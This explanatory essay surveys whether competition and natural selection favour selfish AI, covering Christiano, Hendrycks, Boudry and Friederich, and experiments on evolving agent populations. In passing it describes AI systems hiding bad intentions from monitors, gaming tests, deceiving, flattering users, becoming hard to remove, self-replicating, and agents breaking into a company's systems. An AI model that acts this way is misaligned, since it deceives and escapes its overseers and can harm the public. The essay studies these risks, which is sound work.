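One reader pointed out that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. Another reader doubted that anyone would pay to send happiness to galaxies they will never see. Shulman thought it would be harder to raise money for Locusts, because a launch takes an enormous collective effort and few people would support one purely for expansion. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would deliberately build Locusts, but it doesn't apply to Locusts that develop from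 something else.

### Why selection need not favour selfishness

Christiano thinks people are wrong to expect competition to become cut-throat and empathy to vanish. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first starts making people happy straight away, the second will expand unopposed. So the first has good reason to gather resources too, or to join with others to stop the second.

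Bostrom and Omohundro made the same point about capable AI agents with almost any goal. Christiano finds this hopeful because it means an altruist can compete as hard as an egoist while remaining altruistic.

The history of life doesn't look much like this. Christiano's explanation is that animals hardly plan. A fox doesn't decide what to eat today by considering the state of the world in a thousand years, so selection could make foxes spread only by giving them drives for food, sex and territory. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want to grow only as a means to something else struggle to do so without compromising their values.

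A far-sighted plan also can't spread by inheritance unless the heirs share it, and parents can't pass on their values exactly. A charity has the same problem, because to last it has to hire new people, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the population they come from. If each generation of staff keeps 70% of what was distinctive in the previous generation's aims, only 17% is left after five generations.

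Christiano expects both limits to disappear if people build machines or organisations that plan well and can choose the values of their successors. Selection would still favour agents that care about the long run, but would otherwise stop discriminating between values. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and they may work to shape government a century from now instead of trying to win today. He calls this selection for patience "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

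The example about children is doubtful, since a child is just the kind of unreliable copy he has described. The rest of the argument is strong, but its conclusion is more limited than it may seem. Among equally patient planners with perfectly stable values, the covariance between goodness and fitness in Price's equation is zero. Selection would no longer make the world worse by human standards, but it wouldn't make it better either, because the planners' initial mixture of values would persist.

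### What the patient would want

To describe that mixture, Christiano suggests that people think more high-mindedly about the far future than about next week, that most want their values to improve with reflection, and that even those who care most about their own nation or family rarely want it to have a large share of civilisation's resources. He guesses that if people with different long-term values bargained successfully, the result would be worse than his own ideal by perhaps a factor of 10 and probably not by a factor of 1,000. He admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

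He also thinks that altruists could produce most of the world's value with only 1% of its resources. To do so, they would have to produce more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else. He thinks this is possible because self-interested people have little motive to create large new populations or to make sure their members enjoy their lives. Self-interested people might leave most resources to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival but feel no joy.

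Both estimates assume that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Readers who reject that view will probably find the 1% claim much too high. Also, if a small group can outweigh everyone else because it creates happiness on purpose, a small group that creates suffering on purpose might too.

### The arithmetic of saving

Christiano's remark about investors has a simple mathematical form. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so that doubling what someone spends always adds the same amount. Suppose also that the investor discounts the future at a constant rate ρ. At a rate of 1%, satisfaction a year from now counts about 1% less than the same satisfaction today. The best plan for such a person is to spend a fraction ρ of their wealth each year, so if wealth earns a return of r, it grows at the rate

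g = r − ρ

At a return of 5%, an investor with a discount rate of 1% gets richer by 4% a year, while an investor with a discount rate of 2% gets richer by 3% a year. If they start with equal wealth, the more patient investor has e^5, or about 148, times as much as the other after 500 years. Even if the patient investor starts with only 1% of their combined wealth, that share grows to 60% over the same period.

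The patient investor spends half as much as the impatient one at first, but more in every year after the 69th, because they have much more money by then.

However, selection reliably favours patience only where property is secure and values last, and Bostrom had doubted both. Suppose the patient fortune faces an extra 1% risk each year that someone will confiscate all of it, perhaps because large fortunes attract governments and thieves. Its chance of escaping confiscation for 500 years is then about e^−5, or one in 148, which on average cancels the whole advantage of patience. Heirs who inherit the money but not the patience would do the same damage.

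### Patient fanatics

Neil Crawford's main objection in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024) is that a discount rate measures how much someone cares about the future, not what they want from it. A missionary, a nationalist and a stamp collector can all have a discount rate of zero. Crawford wrote the paper at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies ways to prevent extreme suffering in the future.

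Crawford breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes them all.

1. People who care most about the future will have a disproportionate influence on it.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's, by his own lights.
3. If both of these are true, the future will be good.

He tests the second premise with the replicator equation. In his example, people with roughly Christiano's values start as 1% of the population, and everyone else is a short-termist. If the first group spreads at a rate of 1.5 and the short-termists at a rate of 1, the first group reaches 60% in ten steps. A step might be a year or a decade, depending on how quickly the ideas spread.

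Then Crawford adds fanatics, who start with only 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. His assumptions give these shares:

| Steps elapsed | People with roughly Christiano's values | Fanatics | Short-termists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| 12 | 11.7% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

Christiano's allies multiply twentyfold in the table's first eight steps because they spread faster than the short-termists, but they shrink once most of their competitors are fanatics. Someone who looked only at those eight steps might think he was right.

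Crawford grants that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups start with 95% of the population and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. Christiano's allies always spread at 1.5. At every step some fanatical group is spreading faster than the allies, but by the time each group has had one turn, the allies have grown from 5% of the population to about 95%.

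The outcome depends on which group spreads fastest on average over a long period, and Crawford thinks nobody knows which that is. Concern for everyone's good has broad appeal in peaceful and prosperous times. In frightening times, people may prefer a simple doctrine with a strong group behind it, and he cites the rise of Nazism in the 1930s. Careful people are often better at getting what they want and more willing to compromise, but fanatics are more willing to seize power.

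Crawford also disputes the first premise. People who care about the whole future and know how little they understand it have good reasons to avoid drastic steps. Short-termists have fewer reasons to hold back, and their decisions can still matter for centuries. His example is President Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

This objection seems weaker. Being cautious is no reason to stop saving, learning or making allies, which is how patience is supposed to win. But caution would be a serious handicap in a race for something that people can claim only once, such as an empty galaxy or control of the first very powerful AI.

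Crawford disputes the third premise, arguing that even well-meaning people in complete control could build AI that doesn't share their values, or lock in values that they would have rejected after more thought. He concludes that we are deeply uncertain whether the future will be good, and that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on it. This is a fair criticism of Christiano's confidence, but it gives little support to the pessimist, who also needs to know which groups will spread.

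### Patient egoists

Egoists who expect to live a very long time might also be patient. For a selfish person, a 2% chance of dying each year works much like a 2% discount rate, because they may die before they can spend what they save. If medicine or mind copying cut that chance to one in a million, the same person could plan as far ahead as any altruist.

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, gives this as one reason he expects altruism to survive only as a minority value. He accepts that Christiano's argument makes it plausible that selection won't eliminate altruism, since strategic altruists can fight for power as hard as anyone. But he expects selection to remove much of the altruism people feel today, because it comes from emotions that are side effects of evolution, not from long-term plans. He expects cooperation between powerful agents to last because it benefits them,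 but he is much less sure about compassion for animals and others who have nothing to offer in return.

Tomasik also doubts that thinking a million years ahead gives anyone much of an advantage over a clever rival who thinks ten years ahead. Corporations and rich people already have great influence over governments, and he doesn't see how caring about the year one million would help anyone displace them. If advanced AI leads to lasting power, he expects rich egoists to buy shares in the companies that build it.

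The saving model partly supports him. It gives an advantage to people who spend less, and a corporation that reinvests all its profits grows at the same rate whether its directors plan for the next decade or the next million years. Growth rates differ only once the short-term planner starts spending its profits, which may not happen for a long time in organisations that reward managers for growth.

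Tomasik is wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change, because a clever person can often construct an equally convincing argument for the opposite conclusion. His default guess is that egoists and altruists will hold power in roughly the same proportions as among today's elites, even if the particular values of both groups change beyond recognition.

### Planners that come too late or cost too much

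Christiano's argument applies fully only to agents that can plan over very long periods and keep their values fixed, and hardly any exist now. A reader of the essay asked why such planners would appear before much more selection had happened, why they would have altruistic values, and how they would survive against simpler competitors.

Timing matters because stable planners preserve the values they start with. In Hanson's world of copied minds, lenders and employers could change the mix of values within a few years by choosing whom to copy. If the survivors then learned to make their values permanent, they would preserve the ones that suited the lenders and employers.

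Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and said he hadn't addressed this. He thought people would more likely than not manage the transition, but he wouldn't put the chance at 90%. His main reasons were that everyone wants the same outcome and that the obstacles aren't yet understood clearly enough to be called insurmountable. The reader replied that many AI researchers seemed content to build a "heuristic soup", a system of useful habits with no clear long-term goal.

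The time needed to keep values stable may be the harder problem. Suppose two AI systems repeatedly redesign themselves, and each redesign doubles the system's wealth. One takes 12 months per redesign. The other takes 13 because it spends a month checking that its successor will have the same goals. After 130 years, the careless system has completed 130 redesigns and the careful one 120, so the careless one owns 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much.

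By then the careless system may want something that its first version would have hated, but that doesn't save the careful one. Indifference to what one's successors want spreads in this example, and selection can favour it without favouring any of the goals that the systems gain and lose.

Christiano answered that a competitor that can't reason about the future looks weak in the long run and could probably win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. That seems right about stupid competitors, but the careless system in the example may be very intelligent and plan everything except the values of its successors. Its real weakness is that it skips a month of checking that might also catch ordinary faults. If the checking does catch them, the careful system could be faster overall.

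In 2019 Christiano named the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong values could use to gain influence, people with similar resources have a matching strategy that works about as well. In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that this "may well be false in important ways".

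Good agents may refuse to use some strategies that their rivals can use, such as lying and stealing, even when these would help. The most competitive way to run an economy might involve tyranny or suffering, which would force a good agent to choose between losing and doing what it wants to prevent. Good agents may also want to stop and think about what is worth doing. A reader of the talk added that this pause alone could put them behind in a race to launch the first space probes.

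Carlsmith includes among these handicaps the burden of preventing value drift and the possibility that some values are easier to persuade people of. A member of his audience objected that bad agents could have such handicaps too. Carlsmith agreed that he was being "a little cheat-sy", because he could search all possible value systems for one that would beat good values. The patient altruist only needs to keep up with the rivals that actually arise. Still, carelessness and dishonesty are common enough that she should expect to find them in some of those rivals.

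### Spending that cannot wait

An altruist who wants a certain number of happy lives to exist can wait a billion years to create them. But most of what people now call kindness, such as giving one's parents a comfortable old age, is for people or animals that are already alive, and it can't help them if it comes too late.

Not every cost of this sort is ruinous. Suppose a community and its machines earn 5% a year, and keeping the people safe and comfortable costs a fixed 1% of the community's starting wealth each year. A rival starts with the same wealth and earns the same return, but has no people to support. The community falls behind at first, but its wealth grows while the cost stays the same, so after a century supporting the people takes less than 0.01% of its wealth each year. In the long run the community has 80% as much wealth as its rival and falls no further behind in percentage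 terms.

If the cost starts at 5% of the community's wealth instead, it uses up the entire return and the community never grows. The cost could also use up the return later if the human population, or the standard of living it expected, grew as fast as the economy. So a rich society can probably afford to look after its people and still compete, provided it starts early enough and keeps the cost growing more slowly than its income.

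Another problem, according to Carlsmith, is that biological humans are frail, so an enemy that threatens them may be able to force their protectors into concessions. This tactic would not work against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, because it has no dependants to threaten.

Christiano accepts that concern for the near term will lose influence. If he is right, the altruism that survives might be a general wish for the universe to contain happiness, held by agents that have spent a very long time passing up chances to create it. That would be far better than Bostrom's economy without consciousness, but it would leave out much of what people hope to preserve.

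### Whether a safe time to spend ever comes

In the saving model, an agent with a discount rate of zero cares equally about all times. At a return of 5%, they can do 5% more good by waiting another year. The same is true every year after that, as long as the returns continue, so they never do any good. To avoid this, a patient agent needs some point at which waiting no longer lets them do more good.

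In Shulman's scenario, the race ends when every reachable galaxy has an owner. Whether the owners can then relax depends on how easily they can defend their galaxies. A reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage in space. If the owners must keep building weapons for as long as their neighbours do, they may never be free to devote resources to happiness.

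Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) assumes that the competition continues. He argues that people now have a jumble of habits and desires that led their ancestors to leave many descendants. Such a jumble works badly when the environment keeps changing, whereas an agent that knows its goal can work out what to do in new conditions. So he predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply and consciously value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

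Hanson expects the same result under many kinds of government. If a strong world democracy decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at influencing that democracy. It would also make little difference whether the descendants were biological or artificial.

Hanson thinks people who spend on other things will make up a declining share of the future. His example is someone who builds a useful bridge instead of passing on the genes and culture that made them want to build it. Civilisation gains a bridge now but has fewer bridge-builders later, and Hanson asks whether that is a good exchange. Sometimes it surely is, since a bridge may help thousands of other families who also raise children to build bridges.

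Patient altruists would behave almost identically to the descendants Hanson describes until the altruists began to spend. From then on, the altruists' share would fall if anyone were still competing. Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this is to stop evolution, and that doing so would take a civilisation-wide government and risk slow decay. In a later addition to the post, he allowed that having the most descendants might also serve other values under some conditions, but he thought those conditions would be hard to maintain.

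Long competition might also change the altruists' values. Carlsmith worries that agents may come to value for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means, as a miser does with money. If that makes them more competitive, selection will favour it. A probe that has spent billions of years claiming stars could then have no other goal by the time it reaches the last one.

He argues that Locusts are especially hard to deal with because they have nothing to gain from a truce. An altruist and a paperclip-maker would both rather keep a galaxy than burn it to reach the next one 1% faster, so they can agree not to race. Locusts only want the galaxy as fuel for spreading further. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of control over which competitors arise, and he finds the power this would take frightening.

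A universe of Locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty, and he notes that being nice to allies doesn't imply being nice to the weak. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), observes that Scott Alexander's fear of competition rests on the assumption that human values aren't fit. People did acquire those values under hard competition, but as Bostrom argued, that shows only that love and play were useful to creatures like us.

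Hanson has since moved slightly towards the optimists. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression rather than to decide. Our descendants might deep down want only influence over the future and still sincerely profess many different values, because those values show which groups they belong to. He therefore expects the values they profess to be more like ours than he had thought.

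This is reassuring mainly if agents have to act on the values they profess. Hanson adds that the gap between what agents profess and what they do has to shrink as others get better at watching them. Minds that can inspect one another's decisions might have to devote some resources to the values they claim to hold, just to keep their allies.

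## Whether AI systems will evolve by natural selection, from 2023

The careful and careless machines in that debate were hypothetical, but by early 2023 companies were selling real AI systems to the public and racing to improve them. That March, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this race was likely to subject AI systems to natural selection.

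He thinks competition among companies and armies may come to determine which AI systems spread, whatever their designers want, and that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. If he is right about both, it won't be enough for some developers to build benevolent systems, because others will build less benevolent ones that outcompete them.

### How AI systems meet the conditions for selection

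Hendrycks checks AI development against Lewontin's three conditions. He expects AI systems to vary, since an army, a bank and a household want different things from them. He expects them to inherit traits, because developers start from earlier versions, imitate competitors and reuse the designs and training data that worked. The copying needn't be exact, as long as each version resembles the one before. He also expects some systems to spread further than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off.

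He also thinks AI generations could last minutes, while human generations last decades. A variant that starts as one millionth of the population and gains 1% on its rivals each generation needs about 1,400 generations to become the majority. That takes about 350 years if a generation lasts three months, but less than a day if it lasts a minute.

The right figure depends on what people are copying. A company needs months and a great deal of computing power to train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An AI agent, which uses such a model to carry out tasks, usually also follows written instructions called a system prompt. Anyone can copy and edit a prompt in seconds, so prompts could evolve much faster than the models themselves.

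Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, such as its genes or code, at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, don't need to understand genetics to kill cubs fathered by other males, which they often do and which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. Similarly, a company can scrap a standalone AI system more easily than one that runs its payroll. After several rounds of cost-cutting, most of the remaining systems will be hard to remove, even if none of them tried to survive.

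This definition of selfishness is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it doesn't know what a human is. Tractors would also count as selfish, because they replaced farmhands. So AI systems could all be selfish in this sense without being hostile to anyone. Hendrycks also predicts that they will deceive people and seek power. To support that prediction, he needs to show that these traits help an AI to spread.

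One of his arguments compares an AI whose rule is "don't break the law" with one whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law". The AI with the looser rule has every option the stricter one has and a few more, so it should earn more for its owner. That seems right as long as regulators and customers rarely find out when it breaks the law.

He also argues from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Later programs learned for themselves, and language models picked up abilities that nobody had planned. Each step improved performance but left people understanding the result less. Competition has evidently favoured opaque systems, but it's less clear that it has favoured disobedient ones. A modern language model follows far more kinds of instruction than Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

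### Why kindness towards people might not evolve

Natural selection has produced vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours and worker bees that die defending the hive. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such helpful behaviour would do little for humans.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more therefore satisfies the rule, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. For a first cousin r is 1/8, so the product is only 0.375 and selection works against the same sacrifice. (Hendrycks states the condition back to front, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the slip.)

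An AI isn't a relative of any human, so their relatedness (r in Hamilton's rule) is about zero, and no benefit to people is large enough to satisfy the rule. Between two copies of the same AI, r is 1, and selection favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Kinship would therefore make AI systems loyal to each other. Language models learn from human writing, which is a kind of inheritance, but helping the people who wrote it doesn't in itself produce more copies of the model.

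Reciprocity works between strangers, but only while each has something to offer. Suppose helping a person uses one unit of an AI's resources, and half the people it helps return a favour worth five units. Helping then brings in 2.5 units on average. If the AI becomes so capable that the favour is worth only one unit to it, helping still uses one unit but brings in only half a unit on average. Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and he expects human favours to lose their value to AIs in this way.

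Darwin's argument about loyal tribes suggests that groups of cooperators might win. Hendrycks replies that a group of humans and AI systems would have to outcompete a group of AI systems alone, which it couldn't do if the humans added nothing. Competition between groups can also make their members vicious towards outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

Hendrycks allows that very intelligent machines might work out that harming people is wrong, but he notes that this would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, these truths are good for humans, and the machines act on them. A machine that concluded it should maximise pleasure, for example, might replace people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Someone who gave each of the three conditions a 70% chance, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at 34%.

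All of this applies best to AI systems that no longer need people. While people still choose which systems to run, an AI can spread by being useful to them, as wheat has.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several safeguards and finds faults in each. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but a system may learn only to pass the test, as when Volkswagen built cars that cut their emissions during inspections. Developers can also add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, or look inside a system for signs of deception. But a system could mistake a dangerous plan for a safe one without deceiving anyone, so even a perfect lie detector would miss the danger.

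He also suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and people that stops any one system from seizing power. The coalition would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and the result would be catastrophic if its AI members joined forces against the humans. He wants governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aircraft, and countries and companies to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. He advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, since rights would limit people's control over which ones spread.

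Hendrycks hopes that combining many imperfect safeguards will make up for the weaknesses of each. Three independent checks that each catch 80% of dangerous systems would together miss fewer than 1%. But a system that passes one check by hiding its intentions may well pass the others in the same way, in which case three checks are hardly better than one. His own argument that selection favours concealment is a reason to expect such shared failures.

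### Breeding instead of blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this would make AI systems selfish. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are friendly, because people rarely breed from dogs that attack them. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

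Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet this test because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers can redesign a system from scratch, without waiting for small improvements to add up, and can often foresee roughly what a change will do. Developers also borrow from each other, as other companies do. Boudry and Friederich think this leaves less for natural selection to act on.

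Borrowing may be less reassuring than they suggest. It weakens selection between product lines, but it lets a single feature, even one that makes a product addictive, spread to all of them. On the other hand, an engineer can copy the useful part of a rival's system and leave the rest, whereas a farmer who buys a bull gets all of its genes.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix, where he argues that people who choose AI systems under competitive pressure mostly choose what keeps them in business, so their choices work much like natural selection. For example, a breeder who has to win every race can't select for gentleness unless gentle horses are also fast.

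### The cost of breeding out a trait

Suppose a company has many versions of an AI system and measures how useful each one is and how far it serves itself, for instance by making itself hard to replace. Both traits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.3, so more useful versions tend to be somewhat more self-serving. Each version passes on both traits in full.

In the standard equation for selection on several traits, a trait changes by its variance times the selection pressure on it, plus, for every other trait, the covariance between the two times the pressure on that other trait. The table shows one round of selection.

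| What the company selects for | Change in usefulness | Change in the self-serving trait |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness alone | 1 | 0.3 |
| Usefulness, with a penalty of 0.3 on the self-serving trait | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |

If the company selects for usefulness alone, the unwanted trait also increases. The penalty stops this increase but reduces the gain in usefulness by 9%. After ten rounds, a company that applies the penalty has gained 9.1 points in usefulness. A rival that doesn't apply it has gained 10, but its systems have also become 3 points more self-serving. Customers who look only at usefulness will prefer the rival. If every company has to apply the penalty, it puts none of them at a disadvantage.

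Domestication therefore needs someone to measure the unwanted trait, and it needs all competitors to bear the cost of selecting against it.

Measurement may be the harder part. Suppose the self-serving trait has two equal halves that vary independently, and tests reveal only one. A penalty can stop the visible half from rising, but the test results would then show no change while the hidden half still rose by 0.15 each round.

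Boudry and Friederich think stories about AI systems that hide their selfishness from breeders risk being circular, because a system must already be selfish to want to hide it. But the hidden half in this example rises without any system wanting anything. They also argue that the deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding. That is a fair condition to set, and whether it is met depends on how good the tests are. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they strongly penalised a model for bad intentions visible in its written reasoning, it learned to hide them and kept misbehaving.

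The covariance of 0.3 is also an assumption. If self-serving systems are less useful, the covariance is negative and selecting for usefulness removes the trait, as the computer scientist Pedro Domingos expects. The sign probably differs by trait, since most buyers don't want an assistant that steals from them but many may like one that flatters them.

### What aircraft and reactors suggest

Boudry and Friederich's best historical evidence is that some dangerous technologies became safer while companies competed to sell them. Airlines compete for passengers, who want to fly safely. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of electricity, although early critics had expected competition to erode its safety standards.

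Both industries meet the two requirements from the breeding example unusually well. Everyone can see a plane crash, and regulators make all airlines pay for similar precautions. Passengers choose their flights and are themselves at risk. But a company that buys a ruthless AI agent may profit from it while its competitors or the public suffer.

The nuclear case is less comforting because, as Boudry and Friederich note, strict rules may have held back nuclear power and so worsened air pollution and climate change. The industry became safe, but it competed with coal and gas plants that didn't face the same rules. Strictly regulating one group of AI developers could similarly help the others grow.

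They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because it has so many uses and because engineers often can't explain what a system does. They answer the second difficulty by noting that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes. This breeding sometimes went wrong, and produced some poisonous potatoes.

### Populations of agents under selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the breeding example. Its 20 agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds, each agent had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents that ran out of money left the market, and new agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced them.

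Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). The experimenters ran each market ten times, along with a neutral version in which they removed and copied agents at random.

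| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random copying | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Agents in the second market earned no more for wrong answers than for right ones. But the market selected for short answers, and agents that wrote less got more problems wrong. Across all agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, and the winning prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory".

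The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned this. The random version suggests that rewriting the prompts tended to improve accuracy, although the improvement could have been due to chance. Selection for short answers was strong enough to lower accuracy anyway.

This is a clear case of natural selection on AI agents in an artificial setting. It supports Hendrycks's claim that harmful traits can spread without bad intent, but the trait was poor arithmetic rather than a drive for power. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, because selection produced accurate agents in the market that penalised wrong answers. Real customers would probably notice if an agent got only 10% of its arithmetic right, but they might not notice the same accuracy in unchecked legal research.

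In late 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether cooperation would evolve among agents that could give resources to each other. The better-off half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5. The result of selection may therefore depend heavily on the underlying model. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that because the experiment had no neutral version, it can't separate the effect of selection from a tendency of the models to rewrite strategies in a particular direction.

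In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts and then revised their own instructions. Over time they drifted towards misrepresenting their abilities, even where honest strategies could still succeed, and some came to deny that they were being dishonest. This is evidence that competition can reward deception, but not of selection between agents, because each agent was changing its own behaviour.

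### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen had asked for a more rigorous argument a few weeks after Hendrycks's paper appeared. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he noted that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% and asked why such an extreme conclusion rested on verbal arguments when biology and economics have many formal models. He also complained about the paper's anecdotes, and thought that one of them, about people in Delhi breeding cobras to collect a bounty, was probably false.

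Cowen wanted any model of AI evolution to reflect that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least at first, so the systems will evolve to please people. He also wanted it to reflect that people can use contracts that reward an AI for good results, as employers do with workers they can't watch, and can stop investing in systems that shirk.

These are good points, but an AI can please people without benefiting them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering, and admitted it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

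*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model of roughly the kind Cowen requested. In it, lineages of AI copies compete, and all the copies in a lineage share the same design. In every generation, each copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to help people or uses all of its resources to make more copies. People then reward the copies they believe have helped them. They identify helpful and unhelpful copies correctly with probability s, and the reward, B, is measured as a fraction of what a copy normally earns.

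Selection makes every copy helpful if

rB ≥ c, where r = 2s − 1

This closely resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of kinship. If helping uses 10% of a copy's resources and people judge correctly 90% of the time, r is 0.8 and a reward of 12.5% is enough. At 60% accuracy, the reward must be 50%. If people can only guess, no reward works, because unhelpful copies receive it just as often.

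Helpfulness can sometimes survive without such rewards. Lo and Zhao suppose that a disaster, such as a flaw in the shared software, occasionally strikes a whole lineage at once, and that people prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Being helpful then works like insurance. When people offer only restoration, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

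as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Here p is the chance of a disaster in each generation, and k is the AI's own ability to recover, as a fraction of the human ability to restore it. The table uses a 2% chance of disaster and a 10% cost of helping.

| People's accuracy (s) | AI's own ability to recover (k) | Helpful share of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
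| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

Even with perfect judgment, people get helpful behaviour only a fifth of the time. If their judgment is slightly worse, or the AI has a modest ability to repair itself, they get none. This supports Hendrycks's expectation that reciprocity will fail once AI systems can manage without people, but it also shows that well-aimed rewards can work until then.

Lo and Zhao find that careful judgment may be hard to sustain, because those who check AI systems bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Very strong penalties can also backfire if they make evading the checks more profitable than behaving well. But the model allows only two kinds of behaviour and assumes that whatever an AI does for itself harms people. Boudry and Friederich could also object that the model's human judges respond to what AI systems have done, whereas engineers can change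 a system's design before releasing it.

### Machines that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. Selection could then favour whatever helped the systems survive. In a summary of their paper for general readers, Boudry writes that the work made him take such scenarios more seriously, while Friederich became less worried that evolution would produce selfish AI.

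The two philosophers add that feral AI systems might plan their own evolution, and they doubt that a superintelligent machine would leave its evolution to a blind process. But a machine that plans its successors doesn't control what other machines do. Companies also plan carefully and still lose to competitors. If the machines did take charge of their own evolution, this argument gives no reason to think they would select for traits that people like.

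The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured some of the skills that a feral system would need. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, contain 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files, installing copies and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

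In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests measure separate skills in controlled settings, but a system must succeed at every essential step to spread. Feral evolution would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways, because a program that makes only perfect copies of itself can spread to many computers without evolving.

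In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious failure of control, but by the same standard it would count as natural selection only if taking part had changed how widely an agent, or the model behind it, was copied.

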